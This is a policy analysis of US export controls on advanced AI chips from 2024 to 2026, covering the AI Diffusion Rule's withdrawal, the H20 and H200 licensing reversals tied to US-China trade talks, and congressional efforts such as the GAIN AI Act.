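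How long a control lasts depends partly on why officials support it. An official who wants to limit China's computing power and one who wants leverage in trade talks can both support the same restriction until China offers something in return for removing it. Before the 2024 election, *Biden vs. Trump*, by the consulting firm The Asia Group, described Trump's first-term approach as transactional and focused on companies, and warned that in a second term he might impose or withdraw restrictions to help with trade negotiations.

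## Why was the AI Diffusion Rule withdrawn in 2025 when other late Biden rules were kept?

In the seven weeks before Donald Trump returned to office on January 20, 2025, BIS issued three sets of chip controls. His administration kept two and rejected the third, the AI Diffusion Rule, before companies had to comply with it. BIS wrote all three under the same statute, so comparing them gives some idea of why a new president drops one control and keeps another.

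The new administration did not loosen all chip controls. In April 2025, a month before it withdrew the Diffusion Rule, it required a license for Nvidia's H20, a chip that Biden's officials had not restricted.

### The December 2024 rules and the foundry rule

On December 2, 2024, BIS added 140 organizations to the Entity List. *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024) reports that BIS also removed three organizations from the Validated End-User program, which lets approved buyers receive some controlled goods without a separate license for each order.

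A second December rule restricted goods, including high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside a processor and supply data fast enough to keep it working. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), a law firm's summary, counts eight new codes on the Commerce Control List and changes to eight more, covering memory, chipmaking machines and related software. The rule took effect immediately, though companies had until December 31 to comply with certain parts, according to *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024). Exporters were therefore already following it when Trump took office.

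BIS published the foundry due diligence rule on January 16, 2025. A foundry makes chips that other companies design, and it may not know what a design is really for. A customer that isn't on any list of restricted companies can order chips and pass them on. In 2024 analysts found a TSMC-made chip inside a Huawei AI processor, although TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei four years earlier.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded by reversing the burden of proof. A foundry must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data center chip unless it can show otherwise. It can do so, for example, if BIS has approved the designer or if a trusted packaging company confirms that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. (Nvidia's A100 has about 54 billion.) BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) presents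 the rule as a response to public requests for clearer procedures. Agencies often describe their rules this way, but it is plausible here because a foundry that follows set steps is in a better position if a customer turns out to have lied.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, on January 15, 2025. Earlier controls were meant to stop even small numbers of chips from reaching China and a few other countries. The rule added limits on large numbers of chips going to almost everyone else. BIS wanted to keep the biggest AI data centers and the most advanced models in the United States and a group of trusted partners.

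The rule required a license to export leading AI chips to any country, with exceptions. Companies based in 18 partner countries and territories, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, could generally keep buying without a license if they certified that they met certain conditions. China and other countries under US arms embargoes stayed under the existing strict rules. The remaining countries, including Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, Israel and Singapore, got a limited allowance.

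BIS wrote the allowances in total processing performance (TPP). An H200 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Suppose a Polish company wanted to buy H200s in 2025:

- For up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 chips, it needed no license, though BIS had to be told.
- For a larger order, the seller needed a license, and the chips counted toward a national allocation of 790 million TPP through 2027. That is about 50,000 chips for all of Poland, and BIS could double it if the Polish government promised to protect them.
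- If the company passed a security review, it could have its own allocation in each country where it operated. This began at about 40,000 chips in early 2025 and rose to about 320,000 in 2027.

These figures come out as such round numbers that BIS probably calculated them in H100s, which have the same score as H200s. It set the company allocations to keep these data centers about a year behind the size needed to train the most advanced models.

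American companies faced limits too. A company that applied for the status that let it build data centers around the world without individual licenses had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. It could put no more than 7 percent in any single country outside the partner group.

The rule also controlled model weights for the first time. Anyone who copies a model's weights has, in effect, copied the model and can send it abroad in moments. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), the control covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations whose developers had not released the weights publicly. People abroad could still use such models over the internet.

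### Why only one of the three was dropped

| | December 2024 rules | Foundry rule | AI Diffusion Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | December 5, 2024 | January 16, 2025 | January 15, 2025 |
| Compliance due | At once, or by December 31, 2024 | January 31, 2025 | Mostly May 15, 2025 |
| Who felt it most | Chinese chipmakers and their suppliers | Foundries and packaging companies | Chip buyers in most of the world |
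| Position in late 2026 | Memory control still in the regulations | Tightened | Mostly rescinded |

The foundry rule came out a day after the Diffusion Rule, only four days before the handover, and was kept, so lateness can't explain the difference. Being late may still have hurt the Diffusion Rule, since the people who designed it left office before they could defend it or fix its problems.

The compliance dates look more important. The Diffusion Rule gave companies four months to prepare, so the new administration had to decide whether to start enforcing it. Opponents had those four months to lobby, and no exporter had yet built a business around the new licenses. By contrast, the foundry rule required compliance eleven days after the inauguration, when few of Trump's export control officials were in place. But the dates explain only why the Diffusion Rule was easy to drop. The administration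 had another 22 months to withdraw the foundry rule, and it made that rule stricter.

The biggest difference was how many countries the rules targeted. The December rules and the foundry rule caused trouble for companies all over the world, but their purpose was to keep technology from China. BIS had also exempted exports from countries with equivalent controls, such as Japan and the Netherlands, from parts of the December rules. The Diffusion Rule, by contrast, limited what Poland could buy for its own use. The European Commission complained that it treated some EU members worse than others, and Nvidia called it "misguided" on the day BIS announced it. Morrison Foerster describes the withdrawal as coming amid protests from industry and allies.

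China's opposition seems to have mattered less at this stage. Within a day of the December rules, China banned exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, to the United States in response, but Trump's officials still kept the rules.

Trump's officials also disagreed with the Diffusion Rule's basic idea. Biden's officials thought that selling too many chips abroad could let rivals catch up or steal the technology, while Trump's officials worried more that countries that couldn't get American chips would eventually buy Chinese ones. When Commerce announced that it was dropping the rule, Trump was in Saudi Arabia, where Nvidia had just agreed to sell thousands of its newest chips to a state-backed company. Saudi Arabia already needed licenses under the 2023 controls, but the Diffusion Rule would have capped the total it could buy.

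Comparing the three cases cannot fully separate these causes, because the AI Diffusion Rule alone combined a long delay, wide coverage and strong opposition. The wide coverage probably led to the other two. It gave allies and chip companies a reason to object, and BIS said it had delayed compliance because the rule placed new global requirements on a fast-moving industry.

### Eighteen months between announcement and repeal

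On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department issued a press release calling the Diffusion Rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The department said that officials would not enforce the rule and promised a replacement. Although it was giving up the global system, it released guidance the same day that included a warning about letting Chinese companies use American chips to train AI models, a problem it would return to in November 2026.

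The Commerce Department's plans were vague from the start. It said in the web version of its press release that it had "announced" a rescission, but in the PDF that it had "initiated" one. In its regulatory agenda, it said it would rescind "portions" of the rule and issue a more streamlined framework. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) reports that BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026. Commerce withdrew that rule in March without publishing it.

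Meanwhile Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, had asked GAO, Congress's audit office, whether Commerce could do this by press release. Her question concerned the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before it can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to use fast-track procedures to reject the rule.

GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision issued on May 12, considered the two announcements in Commerce's press release separately. The planned rescission was not yet a final action, so Congress had nothing to review. The decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule was final, and GAO concluded that this decision was itself a rule. Commerce should therefore have submitted the press release to Congress.

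Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion. Agencies often do this, and GAO has accepted the argument before. In January 2024, GAO decided that the Education Department could ease penalties on late student loan payments for a year without sending Congress a rule, because borrowers still owed the money and interest kept accruing. GAO thought the chip case was different because Commerce was treating the Diffusion Rule's requirements as if they no longer existed. Commerce had also undercut its own case by telling GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".

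GAO's decision changed little in practice. GAO can't make an agency enforce a rule, and Congress could have rejected the non-enforcement policy only by passing a resolution that Trump would have vetoed. But the decision confirmed that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, a year after Commerce had announced its withdrawal. It also means that a president who drops a control by not enforcing it may have to notify Congress, even though ECRA doesn't require this.

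For the most powerful chips, the Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 license requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries into a new worldwide requirement. When Commerce said it would not enforce the worldwide requirement but left the rule's text in place, exporters could reasonably wonder whether it had also stopped enforcing the 2023 requirement.

Commerce answered a year later, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated May 31, which said the older requirement still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), a law firm's note, links the guidance to confusion over the press release. Before the guidance came out, some exporters may have shipped chips they should have held back. The guidance let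 legitimate data centers keep using chips they already had for the time being.

### What the November 2026 rule did

BIS released the replacement on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. It came within days of the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says, unusually, that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council (NSC) wrote it. (An executive order had replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".)

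Treasury doesn't normally write chip controls. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly accused Commerce of acting too slowly on Megaspeed. Trump acknowledged the tension and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a clash with Beijing.

The rule that withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule removed the worldwide license requirement, the control on model weights, and most of the related license exceptions. Morrison Foerster notes that it also restored the earlier list of countries to which exports need a license, which covers China and much of the Middle East and Central Asia. A Polish or Swiss company can again buy Nvidia's best chips without a license.

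Two parts of the Diffusion Rule stayed in force. One is an exception that lets private companies outside the embargoed countries receive advanced chips in order to develop, make or store such products. The other applies the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips worldwide. Without it, a chip shipped straight from TSMC's factories in Taiwan to a data center in Brazil might have fallen outside US jurisdiction.

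Exporters now also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says these countries present an unusually high risk that someone will divert the chips. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The commerce secretary can add other countries, and governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions under the rule.

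The rule requires a license to send advanced chips to any data center abroad that the exporter knows will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies from China or other embargoed countries. In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is very likely, so a seller can't avoid the requirement by not asking. BIS will judge applications case by case.

That is about 750 H200s, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which score about 36,000 each. Either number is small for a large AI data center.

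Suppose a Singaporean company runs a data center in Malaysia and rents 1,000 H200s to a firm from Shanghai. Those chips total about 15.8 million TPP, so anyone sending the company more chips for that purpose needs a license under the data center control. If it rents out only 500, at 7.9 million TPP, the data center control doesn't apply, but the seller still needs a license because the chips are going to Malaysia. Splitting 1,000 chips between two sites that work as one system doesn't avoid the limit, because BIS adds linked data centers together. An American company in Malaysia would be exempt from the country license but not from the data center control.

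The rule also covers data centers that receive their chips legally and find Chinese customers later. Operators that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". This wording reflects a limit on the new control. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that BIS has narrowed its old view that renting out computing power isn't an export, but hasn't fully abandoned it. The main threat to an operator is losing access to the next generation of chips.

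The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos to show people. This could be a large gap, because China's biggest social media and shopping companies also develop AI models, and the same chips can do both jobs. An inspector who counts servers in a Malaysian data center won't learn which job the chips are doing.

The first effects came quickly. *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026) reported on November 26 that Dell, Supermicro and other server makers had been told to suspend shipments to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia. Companies often pause sales until they understand a new rule, so this is weak evidence of how many licenses BIS will eventually grant.

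### How much of the Diffusion Rule came back

The November 2026 rule brought back the part of the Diffusion Rule aimed at China in a stronger form. Under the Diffusion Rule, companies in partner countries that bought chips without a license had to promise not to rent outsiders, including Chinese firms, enough computing power to train a model whose weights BIS controlled. The threshold for those models was 10²⁶ operations, which 750 H200s running at full 16-bit speed would need more than four years to reach. The November 2026 rule therefore applies to Chinese customers renting much less computing power, although BIS may still approve the licenses.

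It is also stricter for some buyers in the five newly restricted countries. Under the Diffusion Rule, a Malaysian company could have bought about 1,700 H200s a year without a license, but now it needs a license for a much smaller order.

The global part of the Diffusion Rule did not come back. There are no national allocations, and American companies do not have to keep half of their computing power at home. The Diffusion Rule limited how much they could build in a country like Malaysia, while the November rule gives them an advantage over local competitors there. Nothing has replaced the control on model weights either, so a developer can store its most advanced model abroad without the security conditions Biden's officials wanted.

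This pattern supports the idea that the Diffusion Rule failed because it covered so much of the world. The same administration that scrapped it was willing to require licenses for exports to friendly countries once it could tie the requirement to diversion to China and spare American companies. But some of the change may have come from later events and from who was handling the work. By November 2026 the Megaspeed affair had made chip diversion a public embarrassment, and Treasury and the NSC had taken over work that Commerce had failed to finish. In May 2025 the same officials might not have wanted these license requirements, or might not have been able to get them past Commerce.

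## Why has the second Trump administration reversed its own restrictions?

Between April and September 2025 the Trump administration imposed three new restrictions on selling chip technology to China. By mid-November it had backed away from all three. It then loosened an older restriction, Biden's near-ban on selling China chips like the H200. These reversals all happened under the same president, and several came out of trade talks in which China could withhold minerals that American factories needed.

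| Target | Start of restriction | Reversal | Instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's H20 chip | April 2025 | Promise of licenses in July 2025, first licenses in August | A letter requiring a license, then approvals |
| Chip-design software | May 2025 | July 2025 | Letters to the companies, then letters withdrawing them |
| Affiliates of listed companies | September 2025 | One-year suspension in November 2025, two more months in November 2026 | A published rule, then two published stays |
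| Nvidia's H200 chip | Biden's chip rules | Announcement in December 2025, new policy on January 15, 2026 | A published change to the license review policy |

### The H20 and the 15 percent share

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20, its weakened chip for China, because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a multibillion-dollar charge on its unsold chips, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). About three months later the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

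The official explanations for this change don't fit together well. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked it to a deal with China over rare-earth magnets. Trump called the H20 "obsolete", which two analysts told The Wire China sounded like Nvidia's private talking points. Then in August the administration began issuing licenses only after Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales. That payment would not reduce any danger the chip posed, and a chip too old to matter would not have needed a license.

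Even the payment was uncertain, because by late August the administration had not formally written the 15 percent share into policy, and BIS had already approved licenses that let Nvidia ship some chips without paying it.

The restriction formally remained in place, but within four months it had stopped blocking most of what it was written to block. An administration official defended the episode to The Wire China by pointing out that "we still controlled a chip that was previously uncontrolled."

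### Chip-design software

Engineers need specialized software to lay out the billions of transistors in a modern chip, and three companies, Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, supply most of it. Restricting this software was therefore a quick way to hurt Chinese chip designers.

The administration reversed its software restriction during a dispute with China over rare earths, metals used in the strong magnets inside car motors and missiles. China dominates their production. US tariffs on Chinese goods reached 145 percent in April 2025, and China responded by tightening its controls on rare earths, which disrupted American car, chip and defense supply chains, according to *Why China Succeeds* (2026). The administration imposed the software restriction in May as retaliation and lifted it in July, after Beijing agreed to resume some rare-earth sales.

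This is the clearest case of bargaining. Nothing about the software's military uses changed in those five weeks. The Wire China also reports that the administration drafted the restriction without BIS staff, who would normally have assessed those uses.

The deal also weakened the US diplomatic position. Matt Axelrod, who ran export enforcement at BIS under Biden, noted that China had long accused the United States of using export controls for economic leverage and that Washington had consistently denied it. Trading a control for minerals makes that denial harder to believe, including for allies that Washington has asked to give up their own sales for security reasons.

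### The affiliates rule and the truce

The affiliates rule of September 30, 2025 was meant to stop listed companies from buying through subsidiaries. BIS added together the shares of all listed owners when applying the 50 percent ownership test. The rule would therefore cover a company owned 30 percent by one listed firm and 25 percent by another, even if BIS did not know the company existed.

On October 9 China announced much broader rare-earth controls. Much like the American foreign direct product rule, they covered some goods made in other countries, in this case with Chinese materials. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of the month and agreed to a truce. China would suspend export controls for a year, while the United States would ease tariffs and restrictions. The affiliates rule stopped applying on November 10.

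The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not mention the truce in its suspension notice. It wrote only that it would keep evaluating the national security and foreign policy interests involved. BIS estimated that the suspension would save exporters 245 license applications over the year, but this small figure leaves out sales for which exporters would never have applied.

When the one-year suspension ran out, BIS extended it to January 10, 2027 without giving a reason. On the day the original American suspension was due to end, China extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 American organizations, also for two months. It attributed this to the eighth round of trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Digitimes' *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) also links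 the American extension to the trade truce. The matching dates are better evidence of a bargain than anything in the American notices.

Two weeks later China extended another suspension, of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, until January 27, 2027. Trump had gone to Shenzhen for the APEC summit of Pacific economies during those two weeks. The suspension began in November 2025, according to People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Because the extensions are short, either government can let its controls return in January if it dislikes how the talks are going.

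### What the H200 rule requires

The H200 was a much bigger concession than the H20. Its performance score is almost seven times as high, and BIS had restricted such chips since Biden's term. Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers, with a 25 percent cut for the government. The announcement followed the summit with Xi and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

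The rule that carried this out appeared in the Federal Register (2026) on January 15. To escape the presumption of denial, an exporter must certify that its sale meets these conditions:

- The chip's total processing performance is below 21,000, and it moves less than 6,500 gigabytes a second to and from memory.
- The total computing power of that model sent to China and Macau is no more than half of what American customers have received since its launch.
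- The sale won't delay any American order for the exporter's advanced chips or take up factory capacity that American customers need.
- No military, military-intelligence or weapons user will get the chips or use them remotely.
- The exporter has told BIS how the buyer screens its customers, how it guards the chips, and which remote customers from China and seven other places will use them.
- A buyer that rents out the chips won't pass on model weights trained on them to undisclosed users without permission from BIS.
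- An independent American laboratory will test samples from every shipment before it leaves the United States.

BIS seems to have set the performance limit to fit products it had already decided to allow. AMD's MI325X, which BIS names as an example, scores about 20,900. Nvidia's newer B200 scores about 36,000 and stays under a presumption of denial.

The 50 percent limit caps a chip's sales to China at half its American sales. If American customers have received a million H200s, up to 500,000 can go to China. A chip weakened specially for China, as the H20 was, has no American sales, so Nvidia can't use this route to export another one.

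The conditions on remote users are the weakest because an American exporter has to rely on what a Chinese cloud company says about its own customers, and BIS would find those claims hard to check from Washington. BIS expected only about 100 extra applications a year, but one application can cover tens of thousands of chips. By September 2025, BIS had also lost at least 30 percent of its export control policy and licensing staff.

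The looser policy covers only shipments from the United States to users inside China and Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites abroad and for shipments from third countries. As a result, a Chinese company should find it easier to get a license for H200s in Shanghai than for the same chips in Malaysia.

### What BIS licensed and Nvidia shipped

By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance, but none had received any. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that BIS approved three more Chinese buyers of Nvidia and AMD chips in July. One was a unit of ZTE, the company Trump had rescued in 2018.

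ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s over the summer, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). The US government had cleared each to buy up to 100,000. For comparison, the AI Diffusion Rule would have given all of Poland a basic allocation of about 50,000 through 2027.

Nvidia reported $107.6 billion in data center revenue for the quarter that ended on October 25, and licensed sales to China made up $2.4 billion of that, or about 2 percent. Colette Kress, Huang's interim successor, told investors in November that these shipments had stopped but didn't explain why.

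About 600,000 H200s were also reportedly sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld permission to import them. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because $2.4 billion in sales would come to only $4,000 per chip, and an H200 sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Either the estimate is too high, or most of those chips are not included in Nvidia's sales figure.

The low shipments are weak evidence of American caution, because Beijing did more than Washington to keep the chips out of China. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

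American policy was still contested in late 2026. In *Scoop*, Caputo and Curi (2026) cite sources who say that Trump approved curbs on Nvidia's China sales three times and that Lutnick stalled them. Later that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions (ABC News, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). He spoke after Congress released information about the Commerce Department's approvals (Broadband Breakfast, *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports*, 2026).

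### Can the government charge for a license?

Apart from ECRA's ban on license fees, the 15 percent share may violate the Constitution, which forbids taxes on exports. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbor charge on exported goods as an unconstitutional tax because it rose with the value of the cargo rather than the services the exporter used. A share of chip revenue also rises with the value of the sale, and it doesn't pay for any service.

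An exporter that can get a license only by paying will find it hard to distinguish the payment from a fee. A defender of the arrangement could reply that it isn't a tax because no law requires anyone to pay. Nvidia and AMD had no right to sell these chips in China, and they agreed to pay for permission that the government could have refused. But by that reasoning, the government could charge for any permission it has the power to refuse.

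The H200 arrangement seems designed to avoid this dispute. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but only shipments from the United States qualify for the looser review, so Nvidia must first import them. The government then collects a 25 percent import tariff. The laboratory tests give officials a security reason for requiring this route. A critic could still call the tariff a disguised export tax, since the chips enter the United States only to be exported again. If customs valued the chips at their full sale price, $2.4 billion of sales would bring in about $600 million.

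Some supporters of the sales also criticized the revenue share. *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership*, from ITIF, a think tank that supports selling some advanced chips to China, argues that the government should raise money through ordinary taxes instead of ad hoc deals with companies that need its approval. If officials come to count on the money, they also have a reason unrelated to security to keep approving sales.

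### Why a control that can be traded may not last

Suppose a restriction would bring security benefits worth 3 and cost American companies 5. An administration weighing only those two things would not impose it. Now suppose there is an even chance that China will offer a concession worth 10 in exchange for lifting it. The expected concession is worth 5, so the restriction has an expected value of 3 − 5 + 5 = 3, and it makes sense for the administration to impose it.

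The restriction probably won't last, though. If China makes the offer, the administration gains by accepting. If China refuses, officials are left with a restriction that does more harm than good, so they still have a reason to drop it. By contrast, a restriction with security benefits of 20 would be worth imposing without any deal, and an offer of 10 would not be enough to get it lifted.

The restrictions an administration adds because it might trade them away are mostly weak ones that it would not keep for their own sake. The software restriction is a good example. The affiliates rule is a less clear example, because it closed a real gap in the Entity List and officials may well have wanted it for its own sake. They still gave it up when China threatened to cut off something more valuable.

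Bargaining can also prevent new restrictions, an effect that a count of withdrawn rules would miss. In July 2026 Gregory Meeks, the top Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that Commerce had not added a Chinese company to its export blacklist since the previous October, the longest gap in more than a decade. He accused Trump of turning export controls into "a bargaining chip". Reuters had reported a month earlier that the department was holding off on blacklisting more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks, including the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory chip maker ChangXin, to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. Kessler replied that enforcing the existing list was important too.

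Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's direct access to Trump may have mattered as much to the H20 and H200 reversals as anything China offered in trade talks. Beijing then kept most of the H200s out, which would be odd if it had made major concessions to get them.

Several officials told The Wire China that the reversals resulted more from a shortage of people to develop a strategy than from a strategy itself. Trump fired the National Security Council's senior director for technology in April 2025, and the administration later closed the directorate that had helped design Biden's controls. This left fewer officials to object when Huang or a trade negotiator asked for a concession. A former official who had worked for both Trump and Biden expected little action on export controls until Trump had done most of what he wanted on trade.

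### Does selling chips keep China dependent?

Administration officials have also defended the sales as good strategy. Lutnick argued in July 2025 that the United States should sell Chinese developers enough chips to keep them dependent on American technology, while holding back the best ones. ITIF argues that sales in China give American companies more money for research and deny Chinese chipmakers the customers they need to grow. It proposes a waiting period of six or twelve months before Chinese companies can order a new chip, which would be more predictable than a separate deal for each product.

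Critics think this gives away the main American advantage. Liza Tobin, formerly of the National Security Council, said the H20 decision handed China "the key to unlock their biggest constraint in the AI race". Saif Khan, who helped design Biden's controls, objected to Trump's idea of selling a weakened version of Nvidia's next generation of chips. He argued that buyers could make up for weaker chips by buying more of them, so unlimited sales would be "tantamount to canceling the chip control policy". The 50 percent limit on the H200 partly addresses his objection, but it still allows a very large number of chips.

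The effect of selling American chips to China depends on whether Chinese chipmakers are limited by demand or by manufacturing capacity. If they can already sell everything they make, American chips don't take business from them and simply add to China's computing power. Trump's own officials disagreed about how many chips China could make. In June 2025 Lutnick told lawmakers that China could make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year, far fewer than it needed. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, later criticized Biden's rules for assuming that China couldn't make enough chips to export.

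If Lutnick's figure was right, the critics have the better argument in the short run. The H200 licenses for ByteDance and Tencent alone would allow as many chips as all of China was expected to make in 2025. In the long run the dependence argument is more plausible, since Chinese factories will expand and will need customers. Beijing apparently takes it seriously, because it has limited H200 imports to protect its own chipmakers. But that also means the plan can fail, since a government worried about depending on American chips can refuse to let its companies buy them.

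### What Trump did not trade

These deals did not cover most of the older controls. Huawei and SMIC are still on the Entity List. The license requirements from 2022 and 2023 remain in force, though Trump has loosened how BIS applies them, mainly for the H200. BIS also kept the December 2024 controls on memory chips, but China still suspended the gallium and germanium ban it had imposed in response.

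The administration also tightened some equipment controls. In August 2025, while it was arranging the H20 payments, BIS issued a rule requiring Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix to get individual licenses to supply their own factories in China. On November 16, 2026, two days before Trump arrived in Shenzhen, BIS released its restrictions on data centers that serve Chinese customers. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes them as the first policy response to the scandal around Huang. The truce had made the administration reluctant to add restrictions, but a domestic scandal led it to do so during the talks.

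## How does agreement between the parties in Congress form and break?

In 2025 and 2026, members of both parties used the annual defense bill, the NDAA, to try to limit chip sales to China. In 2025 negotiators dropped the main proposal, the GAIN AI Act, after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support. The House's December 2026 text of the next bill included three proposals that together went much further, but neither chamber had passed that text as of December 9.

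Sponsors of chip measures like to attach them to the annual defense bill because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, as Faisal (2026) notes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The House and Senate each write a version, and a small group of leaders then negotiates a common text. Other committees oversee export controls (Foreign Affairs in the House, Banking in the Senate), so the negotiators normally want the chairs of those committees to agree before adding a chip measure. Because each chamber then votes on the whole package, a chip measure can become law, or be removed by a few people, without a separate vote.

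A measure with broad support can therefore still fail. If five people must all agree to it, and each has an independent 80 percent chance of agreeing, it survives only about 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵). If each chance rises to 95 percent, it survives about 77 percent of the time. These numbers are only an illustration, because real negotiators influence one another, but a fairly small change in each person's willingness to agree can turn a likely failure into a likely success.

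### The camps

Almost everyone in Congress says China's military should not have America's best chips, but members disagree about which chips to restrict, who should decide, and how much to ask of American companies and allies. Khawam (2026) argues in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* that a bipartisan consensus on restricting these chips lasted for years until the second Trump administration upended it.

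The largest camp wants tighter controls for security reasons. Its Republicans include Senators Tom Cotton, Jim Banks and Pete Ricketts, and Representatives Brian Mast, John Moolenaar and Bill Huizenga. Its Democrats include Senators Chuck Schumer and Andy Kim, and Representatives Raja Krishnamoorthi and Bill Foster. In a statement published by Senate Democrats, Ricketts called the existing controls on chipmaking equipment a "patchwork" that Beijing gets around with front companies. Huizenga's main concern is smuggling.

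Senator Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Banking Committee, supports tighter controls partly because she distrusts Nvidia. She wants Congress to set the policy so that executives can't negotiate it away, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). A senator could share that view without a strong opinion on how dangerous Nvidia's H200 chip is.

The chip industry's allies argue that new mandates would hurt American companies more than China. In September 2026 the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, led a letter asking congressional leaders to keep a chip-tracking requirement out of the defense bill. The group argued that the requirement would make foreign customers distrust American products. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican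 congressman, also argued for leaving the chip measures out of the bill.

But concern for American companies can also lead members to support controls. American toolmakers face stricter rules on China than their Dutch and Japanese competitors do. Ricketts complained that this "puts American companies last" and proposed making the allies tighten their rules.

People who want American chips to become the world standard share some of the industry's conclusions, but they aim to keep other countries dependent on American technology. The best-known advocates of this view, including Trump's AI adviser David Sacks, are outside Congress. When Mast scheduled a committee vote in January 2026 on a bill to review chip sales, Sacks opposed the bill, according to *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China*. One source thought a media campaign against the bill had improved its chances.

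The remaining camp is harder to identify because its members may agree with Cotton about China but don't want to fight a president of their own party. Their influence shows mainly in what leaders leave out of bills, as when Congress dropped the Senate's attempt to restore the ZTE ban in 2018. Republicans who want tighter controls try to make them easier for these members to support by linking them to the president's agenda. In a statement from Congressman Bill Huizenga's office, for example, Moolenaar presented chip tracking as a way to carry out Trump's AI Action Plan.

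### How negotiators removed the GAIN AI Act

Banks and Warren led the GAIN AI Act in the Senate. To get a license to send an advanced AI chip to China or another country of concern, a company would have had to certify that it had given American customers the first chance to buy and had no backlog of American orders.

The act would have come close to banning sales to China during a chip shortage and done very little during a glut, whatever the chips' military value. If Nvidia had 100,000 chips and American customers wanted 110,000, it couldn't have sold any to China. If American customers wanted only 90,000, it could have applied to sell the other 10,000 to China.

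The act's design helped bring the parties together. Republicans could describe it as putting American buyers first and Democrats as a limit on Nvidia, and nobody had to agree on how dangerous a particular chip was. Nvidia replied that it didn't deprive American customers to serve foreign ones, and that the act would restrict competition to solve a problem that didn't exist.

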